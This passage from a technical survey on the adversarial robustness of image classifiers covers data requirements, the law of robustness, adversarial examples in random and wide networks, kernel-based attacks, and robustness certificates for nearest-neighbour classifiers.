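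Classes can be hard to learn even when they are separated. The concentric spheres are 0.3 apart, so a sphere halfway between them would be a perfect and robust boundary. Separation helps a nearest-neighbour classifier if it has enough examples, but here the classifier fails on the outer sphere because, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out, points there generally lie closer to the inner sphere's points than to one another.

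### How much data robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to a shortage of data. Under attack, their adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of the test images. To find out whether a better method could close such a gap, they studied a simple problem with two classes. The average input is θ in one class and −θ in the other, with Gaussian noise in each feature.

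Robustness requires a much better estimate of θ than accuracy does. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. It misclassifies well under 1% of new inputs, because the small signals in 10,000 features add up and the noise mostly cancels. But an L-infinity change of about 0.25 reverses its decision on a typical input, by the dual-norm formula. The required change rises to about 0.86 if the weights are the average of 25 such examples, and to 1 if they are θ itself.

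Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs extra examples to be robust when θ is itself random. In their setting, with noise that grows as d^(1/4), one example is enough for 1% error in any number of dimensions d. For a fixed L-infinity budget, robust learning needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The attacker subtracts the best estimate of the class average that the training data allow. With few examples, this estimate is small in every feature, so it fits within the budget. After the subtraction, the training data provide no way to tell inputs from the two classes apart. The same change works against every learning method, so transfer can arise from the data in this way too.

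In similar models, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) reports that more data can widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers before shrinking it.

In a second problem, the Bernoulli model, the number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the model class as well as the data. Every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. If it agrees 60% of the time, even a linear classifier whose weights match the pattern perfectly gains only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per feature on average, so an L-infinity change of about 0.2 cancels its score. Learning weights that resist even smaller changes takes many examples.

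Replacing each feature with its sign before the linear step fixes this. If the attacker can change each feature by less than 1, +1 stays positive and −1 stays negative, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example is then as accurate under attack as without it. The data contain enough information for robust classification, but a linear classifier cannot use it because its output responds to every small shift in a feature. Thresholding does not help in the Gaussian problem, because the features take continuous values and the attacker's changes blend in with the noise.

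Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer in front of a convolutional network, the network needed far fewer MNIST examples to reach good robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, it came close to the best published results even with ordinary training, although they tested it only with PGD. A similar layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

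### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require larger models. One measure of a model's sensitivity is its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of L2 change in the input. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2021) conjectures that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits n data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). If so, keeping this constant small would take roughly one neuron per data point.

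Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general version. For a model with p parameters that fits n inputs of dimension d more closely than the noise in their labels should allow,

Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the fit goes below the noise level. Fitting n points takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. The law has three conditions: the output must change smoothly with the parameters, which must not be extremely large; the inputs must come from a distribution with strong concentration, or a mixture of such distributions; and the labels must be partly random.

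The proof again uses concentration, which implies that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L gives nearly the same output on almost all inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1, with a probability of about exp(−nd/L²) for n points. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

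Because of these conditions, the law does not rule out smoothness for every model class. It does not apply to decision trees, because a slight change in a threshold can make a tree's output jump. A kernel machine that stores all its training examples holds about nd numbers, so it can be smooth under the law. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law is nearly tight by placing a smooth bump at each training point. The law also does not apply to models that do not fit the noise, for example because training stopped early.

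Bubeck and Sellke also give speculative estimates of the number of parameters needed for real data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and they take its effective dimension to be between 15 and 150, far below its 784 pixels. By their law, the network then needs one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy became high at between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. These comparisons mix different norms and treat test error as label noise, so the rough agreement on MNIST is weak evidence.

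Bubeck and Sellke found that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer networks with piecewise linear units cannot, which settles the original conjecture for those units up to a logarithmic factor. In such networks, sharp bends in different places cannot cancel out, so a small Lipschitz constant keeps every bend small, however large the weights are. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration condition on the inputs. The bound then falls to about √(n/p), so the extra factor of d in the required model size comes from concentration. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extended the law to weaker concentration, uneven mixtures, models with several outputs, and dependent data points.

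The Lipschitz constant describes the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any real input. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) therefore derives a version of the law for classifiers based on how stable their decisions are on average, and it again requires about nd parameters. None of these results shows that a large model will be robust. According to Peter's survey of related work, models built on random features remain non-robust at every size by one measure of sensitivity, while some other very wide networks reach the law's limit.

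## Theory: random features and very wide networks

The law of robustness limits how smoothly a network of a given size can fit the data, but training may not produce the smoothest fit. For very wide networks, we can often calculate what training produces. Under standard scaling, a network trained by gradient descent behaves more and more like a kernel machine as its width grows.

### From wide networks to kernel machines

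A network with one hidden layer of m neurons computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ σ(wₛ·x)

where each wₛ is a weight vector, each aₛ is +1 or −1, and σ is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training starts from random weights. The m terms then partly cancel and add up to about √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the output at a constant size. Now suppose that x has length 1 and that training moves every wₛ by C/√m. Each neuron changes the output by at most C/m, but all m neurons together can change it by C. The wider the network, the less each neuron needs to move to fit the data.

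If the weights hardly move, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, although it can still be a nonlinear function of the input. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights, ∇w f(x), then acts as a fixed list of features of x, and training only sets their coefficients. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing their lists:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇w f(x) · ∇w f(x′)

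In the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, this kernel stays constant during training, and the network becomes a kernel machine that uses Θ. If training changes only the hidden weights of the network above, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (1/2 − θ/2π)

where θ is the angle between the two inputs, as Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, write it. The second factor is the share of random neurons that are active for both inputs. The kernel therefore depends on the architecture but not on the training data.

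Researchers call this lazy training. A random-features model is simpler still, because its hidden weights stay random and only its output weights are trained. The alternative is feature learning, in which the hidden features adapt to the data. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) obtain this by dividing the output by m instead of √m, which forces each neuron to move by a constant amount however wide the network is. With weight decay, an infinitely wide network of this kind also becomes a kernel machine, but its kernel depends on the training data. The best modern networks learn features, so results about lazy training describe a simplified model of them.

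### Adversarial examples in random networks

A network can be vulnerable to small perturbations even before training. Suppose an input x has d features of typical size 1, so its length is about √d. Let a linear classifier have a weight vector w of length 1 that points in a random direction. This direction is nearly perpendicular to x when d is large, so the score w·x is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A step of length |w·x| along w reaches the decision boundary. With 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 image, x has length about 55. A step of length 2, or 3.6% of the length of x, can therefore reverse the sign of the score for about 95% of random weight vectors.

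Random ReLU networks behave similarly. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for networks whose layers narrow rapidly, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved it for a much wider range of networks. These networks have no constant terms, so f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, where ∇f is now the gradient with respect to the input. With standard random weights, each layer changes the gradient's length by at most a factor of about two, so the length stays of constant order in a network of fixed depth. The gradient's direction is random and therefore nearly perpendicular to x, which keeps the output of constant order too. A step of constant length, about 1/√d of the input's length, should then reverse the output's sign.

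This argument fails if the gradient shrinks or changes direction along the way, and the two proofs rule that out differently. Both assume a fixed number of layers. Daniely and Schacham also assume that each layer is far narrower than the one before. A small move from x switches off only a few of the clearly active neurons, and in a narrowing network the rest keep the gradient's length above a constant everywhere near x. Gradient descent in small steps then reverses the sign within a distance of about √(log d). Bartlett and colleagues exclude only extreme differences in width. They show that the gradient hardly changes near x, so the network is almost linear there and a single step is enough. Both results hold for any fixed nonzero input, with high probability over the random weights, and they confirm the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues for random networks.

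The distance that Bartlett and colleagues guarantee grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also proved that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of d can compute an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives nearly every input the same label.

Later proofs cover more architectures. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width and also covers Gaussian processes, which arise as infinitely wide random networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies concentration of measure to the weights instead of the data. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, and in high dimensions almost every rotation is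 close to one that reverses the output's sign. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that one gradient step also finds adversarial examples for random convolutional networks, again with a perturbation about 1/√d of the input's length.

| Proof | Random network | Main conditions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth, each layer far narrower than the last | gradient descent in small steps |
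| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | fixed depth, no extreme differences in width | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, general activations | large width, with no upper limit | one gradient step |
| Daniely | convolutional, ReLU | fixed depth, many channels | none, existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activations | fixed depth, many channels, little growth in width between layers | one gradient step |

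The convolutional results are informative only if the input has many channels, or values at each position. A colour photograph has three, so the theorems do not strictly cover ordinary image networks.

The limits that concentration of measure places on every classifier depend on the data distribution, but Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any input distribution, including those on which some other classifier would be robust. They also attacked trained networks of two to eight layers that separated odd from even MNIST digits. After rescaling each digit to a length of 28, they found that most of 1,000 digits needed a change of only a few units to be misclassified. This fits the theorem's prediction, but the theorem covers only random weights, and trained networks could be this fragile for other reasons.

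### Whether training removes the fragility

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that two-layer ReLU networks remain vulnerable after lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. For inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, a random network's gradient has length about √d, while its output has constant size. If training moves the weights of each of the m neurons by at most C/√m, it changes the output by at most C. It also changes the gradient by at most C, apart from the effect of neurons that switch on or off, and C is small compared with √d. One gradient step of length about 1/√d therefore still reverses the output's sign. With high probability, every network this close to its random start has a robust error of at least 90% at a perturbation budget of about 1/√d. This holds for any training method,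 so adversarial training can help only if it moves the weights further.

The theorem requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. If those constants are 1, no width satisfies both limits until the input has about three million features, so the theorem does not directly apply to small images. In experiments, however, Wang and colleagues also saw robust accuracy drop sharply at budgets of about 1/√d. Robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values.

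Gao and colleagues (2019) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that adversarial training finds robust classifiers in very wide networks. They assumed that a robust classifier exists close to the network's random initial weights, and their bound covers only errors on the training data. Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that the assumption is false, although the two groups studied slightly different networks. The theorem does not conflict with the law of robustness, which allows large networks to be smooth but does not imply that the smooth solutions are near the initial weights.

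Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, separate the effect of the random start from that of the task. A lazily trained network computes its initial random function plus a learned correction, so if the starting weights are too large, it inherits the random function's sensitivity. But they also find a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in fully trained networks with unlimited data. In their example, the inputs are Gaussian, and a network with m quadratic neurons has to learn a quadratic function, xᵀBx plus a constant. The network learns the m directions in which B has its largest eigenvalues. Its sensitivity, measured by the average squared length of its gradient and divided by that of the true function, approaches

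S = (sum of the m largest squared eigenvalues of B) / (sum of all of them)

and its normalized test error approaches 1 − S. If B has 1,000 equally large eigenvalues and the rest are zero, a network with 500 neurons has half the true function's sensitivity and a test error of 0.5. With 1,000 neurons, the error disappears and the sensitivity doubles. This trade-off is milder than it sounds, because the most accurate network is only as sensitive as the true function. When the correct answer itself changes with the input, sensitivity to that change is not a mistake. For random-features models, Dohmatob and Bietti attribute a similar trade-off to a mismatch between the true function and the distribution of the random weights.

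Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) argue that classes in real datasets are well separated, and that accuracy and robustness do not conflict when this is so. Dohmatob and Bietti reply that the classes may look separated only because these datasets are small and contain few ambiguous cases, such as cats that look like dogs.

Even where robust networks exist, gradient descent may not find them. Dohmatob and Bietti make this point about the well-separated images that Yang and colleagues measured. Many networks fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends towards particular ones, which is called its implicit bias. Montanari and Wu report that Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that trained two-layer ReLU networks are non-robust if they classify every training example correctly and there are at most √d examples, where d is the input dimension. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images,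 the limit is 55 examples, so the theorem covers only very small training sets.

### Attacks calculated from the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe tested how well the neural tangent kernel predicts the vulnerability of real networks of finite width. After training for a time t on inputs X with labels Y, an infinitely wide network has the average output

f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ(X, X)t)) Y

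where η is the learning rate and I the identity matrix. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, their single-step L-infinity attack changes the input by −yε · sign(∇f_t(x)). An attacker needs the architecture and the training data to calculate this, but not the trained weights or a substitute network.

The experiments trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden neurons on MNIST and on the cars and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the kernel attacks lowered accuracy about as much as attacks that used the networks' own gradients, and both eventually reduced it to 0%. Networks with different random initializations had very similar gradients, all close to the kernel's, which could explain why attacks transfer between networks of the same architecture.

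This fragility came from the kernel and the training data together, not from the random initial weights. Tsilivis and Kempe used small initial weights and subtracted each network's initial output from their measurements, and the kernel attack involves no random weights.

They then split the fully trained kernel machine into parts. The matrix Θ(X, X) has eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output is the sum of one function for each:

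f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y

Tsilivis and Kempe treat each function as a feature and measure how accurately it classifies images on its own, with and without an attack. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. For cars and aeroplanes, the fourth seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many others among the first 100 predicted the class but failed under attack, and looked like noise. Fully connected and convolutional kernels gave similar results on the same data. This would be expected if the vulnerability arises from the data, although all of these kernels come from neural networks.

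The network learns the robust features first. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλᵢt) of feature i, so a feature whose eigenvalue λᵢ is a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to learn. Later in training, the network gains accuracy from more fragile features. Keeping only the most robust features gave some robustness on cars and aeroplanes, but on the ten MNIST digits it did not produce a classifier that was both robust and reasonably accurate.

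Not all kernel machines are fragile, however. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a kernel machine is linear in its features, so a change of size δ in those features moves the output by at most δ‖f‖, where ‖f‖ is the function's norm. This norm corresponds to the dual norm in a linear classifier. For a kernel machine that fits its training labels exactly, ‖f‖² is the sum of (vᵢᵀY)²/λᵢ, where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and Y is the vector of training labels. Fitting labels through features with small eigenvalues therefore makes the norm large and the guarantee weak.

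Adversarial training changes the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 during ordinary training and adversarial training with 20-step PGD at 8/255. In adversarial training, the kernel turned further from its starting point but settled after a few passes through the data. Its final norm was orders of magnitude smaller than after ordinary training, and its 20 largest eigenvalues accounted for a larger share of that norm. They conclude that the network learned new robust features and relied on them more. When they fixed the kernel partway through and continued adversarial training, progress stalled. The earlier they fixed it, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. This agrees with the experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which robustness improved as the weights moved further from their starting values.

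### What fragility before training implies

A small change to the input can reverse the output of a network with random weights. Non-robust features in the data cannot explain this, because the network has not been trained on any data. The cause is the geometry of random weights in high dimensions. The input is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it contributes little to the output, while a small step along the gradient contributes a lot.

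But a random network is also inaccurate, so reversing its answer corrects a mistake about as often as it causes one. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, a random linear classifier typically has a deviation angle close to 90°, and training has to reduce that angle. Lazy training can produce an accurate network without removing this initial sensitivity. The kernel experiments show a second source of fragility, which comes from the data and remains without the effect of random initialization. Neural networks can therefore be vulnerable for both reasons. The first does not apply to nearest-neighbour classifiers, because they have no random weights.

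## Exact computation: nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier's decisions depend on its stored training examples, the distance measure (usually L2) and k, the number of neighbours that vote. When k is 1, we can calculate the minimal perturbation of any input exactly, so the result does not depend on the quality of an attack.

### Finding the nearest error

Each training example has a cell, the set of inputs closer to that example than to any other. With k = 1, the classifier gives every input in a cell the label of that cell's example. An attacker therefore has to move the input z into the cell of an example from another class, and the size of the minimal perturbation is the distance from z to the closest such cell.

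The cells have flat sides, because the points equally far from two examples form a plane halfway between them. After a change δ, the input is at least as close to xⱼ as to xᵢ if

2δ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) ≥ ‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²

This condition is linear in δ. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) take each example xⱼ from another class and find the shortest δ that meets the condition for every xᵢ in the input's own class. Each of these problems is a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. The shortest δ over all xⱼ is the minimal perturbation. For L1 and L-infinity attacks, the problems become linear programs.

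For k = 1, moving the input straight towards examples of other classes until the label changes does not always find the smallest adversarial perturbation, although Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) assumed that it did in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. Suppose the input is at (0, 3), its own class has an example at (0, 0), and the other class has one at (2, 0). The boundary is the vertical line halfway between the examples, so a step of length 1 to the right reaches it. A step straight towards the other example has to be 1.80 long. On MNIST, trying straight lines to ten nearby examples gave an average L2 perturbation of 1.76, whereas the smallest perturbations, computed exactly, averaged 1.49.

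Each MNIST digit has about 54,000 training examples of other classes, and each example gives one quadratic program. Wang, Liu and colleagues start with the closest examples and use a quick lower bound to rule out irrelevant programs, so they solve 2.5 programs per digit on average. For tree ensembles and ReLU networks, the same task is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

### A certificate from two distances

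A simpler calculation gives a certificate. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest training example of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. A change of size ε can increase a by at most ε and decrease b by at most ε. The label therefore stays the same as long as a + ε < b − ε, or

ε < (b − a)/2

Suppose an image's nearest training example is at L2 distance 6, and the nearest one from a different class is at distance 8. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, prove that no L2 change smaller than half the gap, here 1, can alter the decision. An L-infinity change of ε can have an L2 norm of up to ε√d, where d is the number of features, so the certified L-infinity radius is smaller by a factor of √d. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 therefore requires a gap of at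 least about 3.5.

This certificate is usually pessimistic because it covers the worst case, in which a step directly away from one example leads directly towards the other. The distance to the plane halfway between the two examples is (b² − a²)/(2D), where D is the distance between them. For distances of 6 and 8, this is 1 if the examples lie on opposite sides of the input (D = 14), 1.4 if they lie at right angles (D = 10), and 7 if they lie in the same direction (D = 2). Wang, Liu and colleagues calculate this distance for many pairs of examples to get a better lower bound. On MNIST, their bound averaged 1.37, close to the exact 1.49.

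### Comparison with convolutional networks

Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with a normally trained convolutional network, using an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The robust accuracy is exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier and an upper bound for the network.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | nearest neighbour | 96.6% | 72.9% |
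| MNIST | convolutional network | 98.9% | at most 18.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | nearest neighbour | 76.5% | 21.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional network | 90.6% | at most 18.2% |

On MNIST, the two classifiers differ by about two percentage points in clean accuracy and by more than 50 in robust accuracy. Both used the same data without robust training, so much of this difference must come from the model's form. Nearest neighbours are still vulnerable, since small changes make the classifier err on almost a quarter of the digits. On Fashion-MNIST, nearest neighbours also do much worse than Durgule's adversarially trained network, which had 72.98% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

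### More neighbours

A larger k might help, because one unusual training example can no longer determine the label, but it makes exact computation much harder. The label depends on which k examples are closest, so every set of k examples has a potential cell. With 2,000 training examples, there are 2,000 cells for k = 1, up to 1.3 billion for k = 3 and up to 265 trillion for k = 5.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, therefore search only the cells that contain the 50 closest training examples with a different label. This search is still slow, and it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. It took 44 hours when Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, ran it on handwritten 3s and 5s with k = 5. Their own attack, which replaces the vote with a smooth function and follows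 its gradient, has no such guarantee either, but it took five minutes and found smaller perturbations, with an average L2 norm of 3.09 instead of 3.25.

For handwritten 0s and 8s, Wang, Liu and colleagues put the average minimal perturbation between 2.27 and 2.49 for k = 1, and between 2.18 and 3.79 for k = 9, so the classifier with nine neighbours might be much more robust than the one with a single neighbour, or slightly less robust. It is harder to attack, but this could be because the attack is further from the optimum.

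Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that if k stays fixed as the training data grow, the minimal perturbation shrinks to zero wherever the labels around an input are uncertain. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random and k is 3. The chance that three given neighbours all have the wrong label is one in a thousand. But with enough data, the area around any input contains thousands of separate groups of three neighbours, and in at least one group all three labels are almost certain to be wrong. The attacker only has to move the input to that group. With k = 1 and the same noise, the classifier's accuracy approaches 82% and its robustness approaches zero.

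If k instead grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where n is the number of training examples, the classifier becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label. With this many neighbours, the vote is close to its expected value at every point simultaneously, so a small cluster of misleading labels cannot decide it. For MNIST, if the formula's unknown constant is 1, k is about 22,700, more than a third of the training set. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high to use in practice and leave open whether a smaller k would be enough.

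### Pruning the training set

Another option is to keep k small and remove some of the training examples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues remove as few as they can so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least 2r apart, where r is the desired robustness. They call this adversarial pruning. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest such set to remove. For three or more classes, finding it is NP-hard, but approximate solutions still separate the classes.

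They tested pruning on nine two-class datasets, with L-infinity attacks and r = 0.3. The average minimal perturbation for k = 1 rose on all nine, by factors of between 1.2 and 4.7. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Minimal perturbation before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.137 | 0.193 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.070 | 0.097 | 97.5% | 96.5% |
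| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.278 | 100% | 75.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.164 | 69.5% | 66.0% |

The largest gain, on the diabetes data, is misleading. After pruning removed a third of the training examples, the classifier scored 66.0% on the test set, the same as a classifier that gave every patient the same label. The results on the cancer data and MNIST are more convincing, but the gains there are only about 40%, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues had compressed the MNIST digits to 25 features each.

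Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training set, made the classifier less robust on eight of the nine datasets. This is probably because each added example keeps its original label but lies closer to the other class, which creates the close pairs of differently labelled examples that pruning removes.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had earlier proposed a similar method that always keeps examples whose labels are clear from their neighbours. With enough data, it becomes robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. But that classifier, although the most accurate, may not be robust. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that adversarial pruning instead approaches the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r.

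### Data on thin surfaces

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain why nearest-neighbour classifiers might be more robust than networks. They assume that the inputs of each class lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Most directions then lead off the surface, where there is no training data and a network's decision boundary can be anywhere. Moving perpendicular to the surface does not change which training example on it is closest, so the region closest to each example extends a long way in these directions.

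Suppose that the surfaces of different classes are at least 2R apart and that every point on a surface is within δ of a training example of its class. After a change of size ε, an input is at most ε + δ from an example of its own class and at least 2R − ε from every other class. It therefore keeps the correct label if

δ < 2(R − ε)

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare nearest neighbours with a method that is certain to be correct only within a distance R of each training example, which is their model of adversarial training. That method needs the examples to be about twice as dense in every direction along the surface. On one pair of flat surfaces with m dimensions, it needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbours, or about 1,000 times as many when m is 20. Real networks can also be correct outside these regions, so the result does not show that they need this much data.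 The number of examples that nearest neighbours need also grows exponentially with m, so their guarantee is of little use for data such as Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, whose surfaces have 499 dimensions.

They then ran tests on MNIST, using a network made robust to L-infinity changes of 0.3 by Mądry and colleagues' method. At a budget of 0.5, an attack on this network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled 78% of the attacked images correctly. The 78% overstates the nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network. No classifier can have robust accuracy above about 11% at this budget. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey image, and a classifier can give that image only one label, which is correct for at most about 11% of the digits.

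Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, by moving each image away from neighbours of its own class and towards neighbours of other classes. This attack fooled the classifier but not the robust network. However, many of the altered images had begun to look like the other digit. In one case, most people would have seen an 8, but the network still classified the image as a 0 with a confidence of 0.91. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary between digits is closer to the human one. Some of its apparent errors at large budgets may therefore be correct answers. This is much less likely for the errors that Wang, Liu and colleagues found at a budget of 0.1, because a change that small rarely turns one digit into another.

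### Natural images

Hagai and Weiss compared nearest neighbours with adversarial training on 135 two-class problems, one for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on original and perturbed inputs. Training used L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the other two datasets. The L2 budgets, 1.74 and 8.4, are the largest L2 norms those changes can have. The table gives averages over each dataset's 45 pairs, with TRADES tuned separately for each pair.

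| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under L-infinity attack | Under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | nearest neighbour | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | nearest neighbour | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% |

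TRADES did better against the attack it was trained against, and nearest neighbours did better against the other. However, the MNIST figures for nearest neighbours cannot be exact values for the same digits. The L2 attacker can make every change that the L-infinity attacker can, so accuracy should be no higher under the L2 attack. The figure of 85.4% also conflicts with the earlier calculations for 0s and 8s. If the average minimal perturbation is at most 2.49, no more than 30% of the correctly classified digits can withstand a perturbation of 8.4. The CIFAR-10 figures are at least consistent with each other.

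Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 robust CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, all trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Under L2 attacks of size 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget, nearest neighbours had higher accuracy than almost all of them. The comparison shows how narrow the models' protection is, but not that nearest neighbours would beat a network trained specifically for L2.

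The main objection is that nearest neighbours in pixel space are inaccurate on natural images. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, where guessing gives 50%, average clean accuracy was 75.1%, against 95.2% for TRADES with its recommended settings. Hagai and Weiss accept this and do not recommend the method for classifying images from pixels. Of the images each method classified correctly, 78% survived the L-infinity attack for nearest neighbours and 79% for tuned TRADES. This comparison may favour nearest neighbours, because the less accurate classifier's correct answers may include a larger share of easy images.

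Nearest-neighbour classifiers are inaccurate on CIFAR-10 and lose a quarter of their accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1, so these results do not refute the view that adversarial examples arise from the data alone.

### Nearest neighbours on learned features

To improve the low accuracy, Papernot and McDaniel proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) to compare images by a network's learned features instead of their pixels. Their method passes an image through a trained network, finds the training images with the most similar features at each layer, and predicts the most common label among them across all layers. It also gives each prediction a credibility score, which is low if unusually many of these neighbours have a different label. Papernot and McDaniel expected adversarial examples to have low scores.

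Papernot and McDaniel's method, with 75 neighbours per layer, had a clean accuracy of 98.83% on MNIST, compared with 95.74% for nearest neighbours on pixels and 99.24% for the network alone. Their own attack moved an image's first-layer features towards those of one image from another class. It reduced accuracy to 88.91% at an L-infinity budget of 0.2. In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked all layers at once, using a smooth approximation of the vote. Their attack reduced accuracy to 17.44% at the same budget and to zero at 0.3.

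Rejecting every image with a credibility score below 0.1 would have reduced clean accuracy to 91.15% and still let through 28% of the successful adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2, even though the attack was not designed to raise the score.

The certificate explains why the robustness does not carry over. It covers changes in the features, but the nearest-neighbour rule does not reduce the network's sensitivity to changes in the pixels. Suppose an image's features are at a distance of 6 from the nearest example of its own class and 8 from the nearest example of another class. The label is then safe until the features move by 1. But if the network can magnify a change in the pixels by a factor of 20, this guarantees safety only for pixel changes smaller than 0.05.

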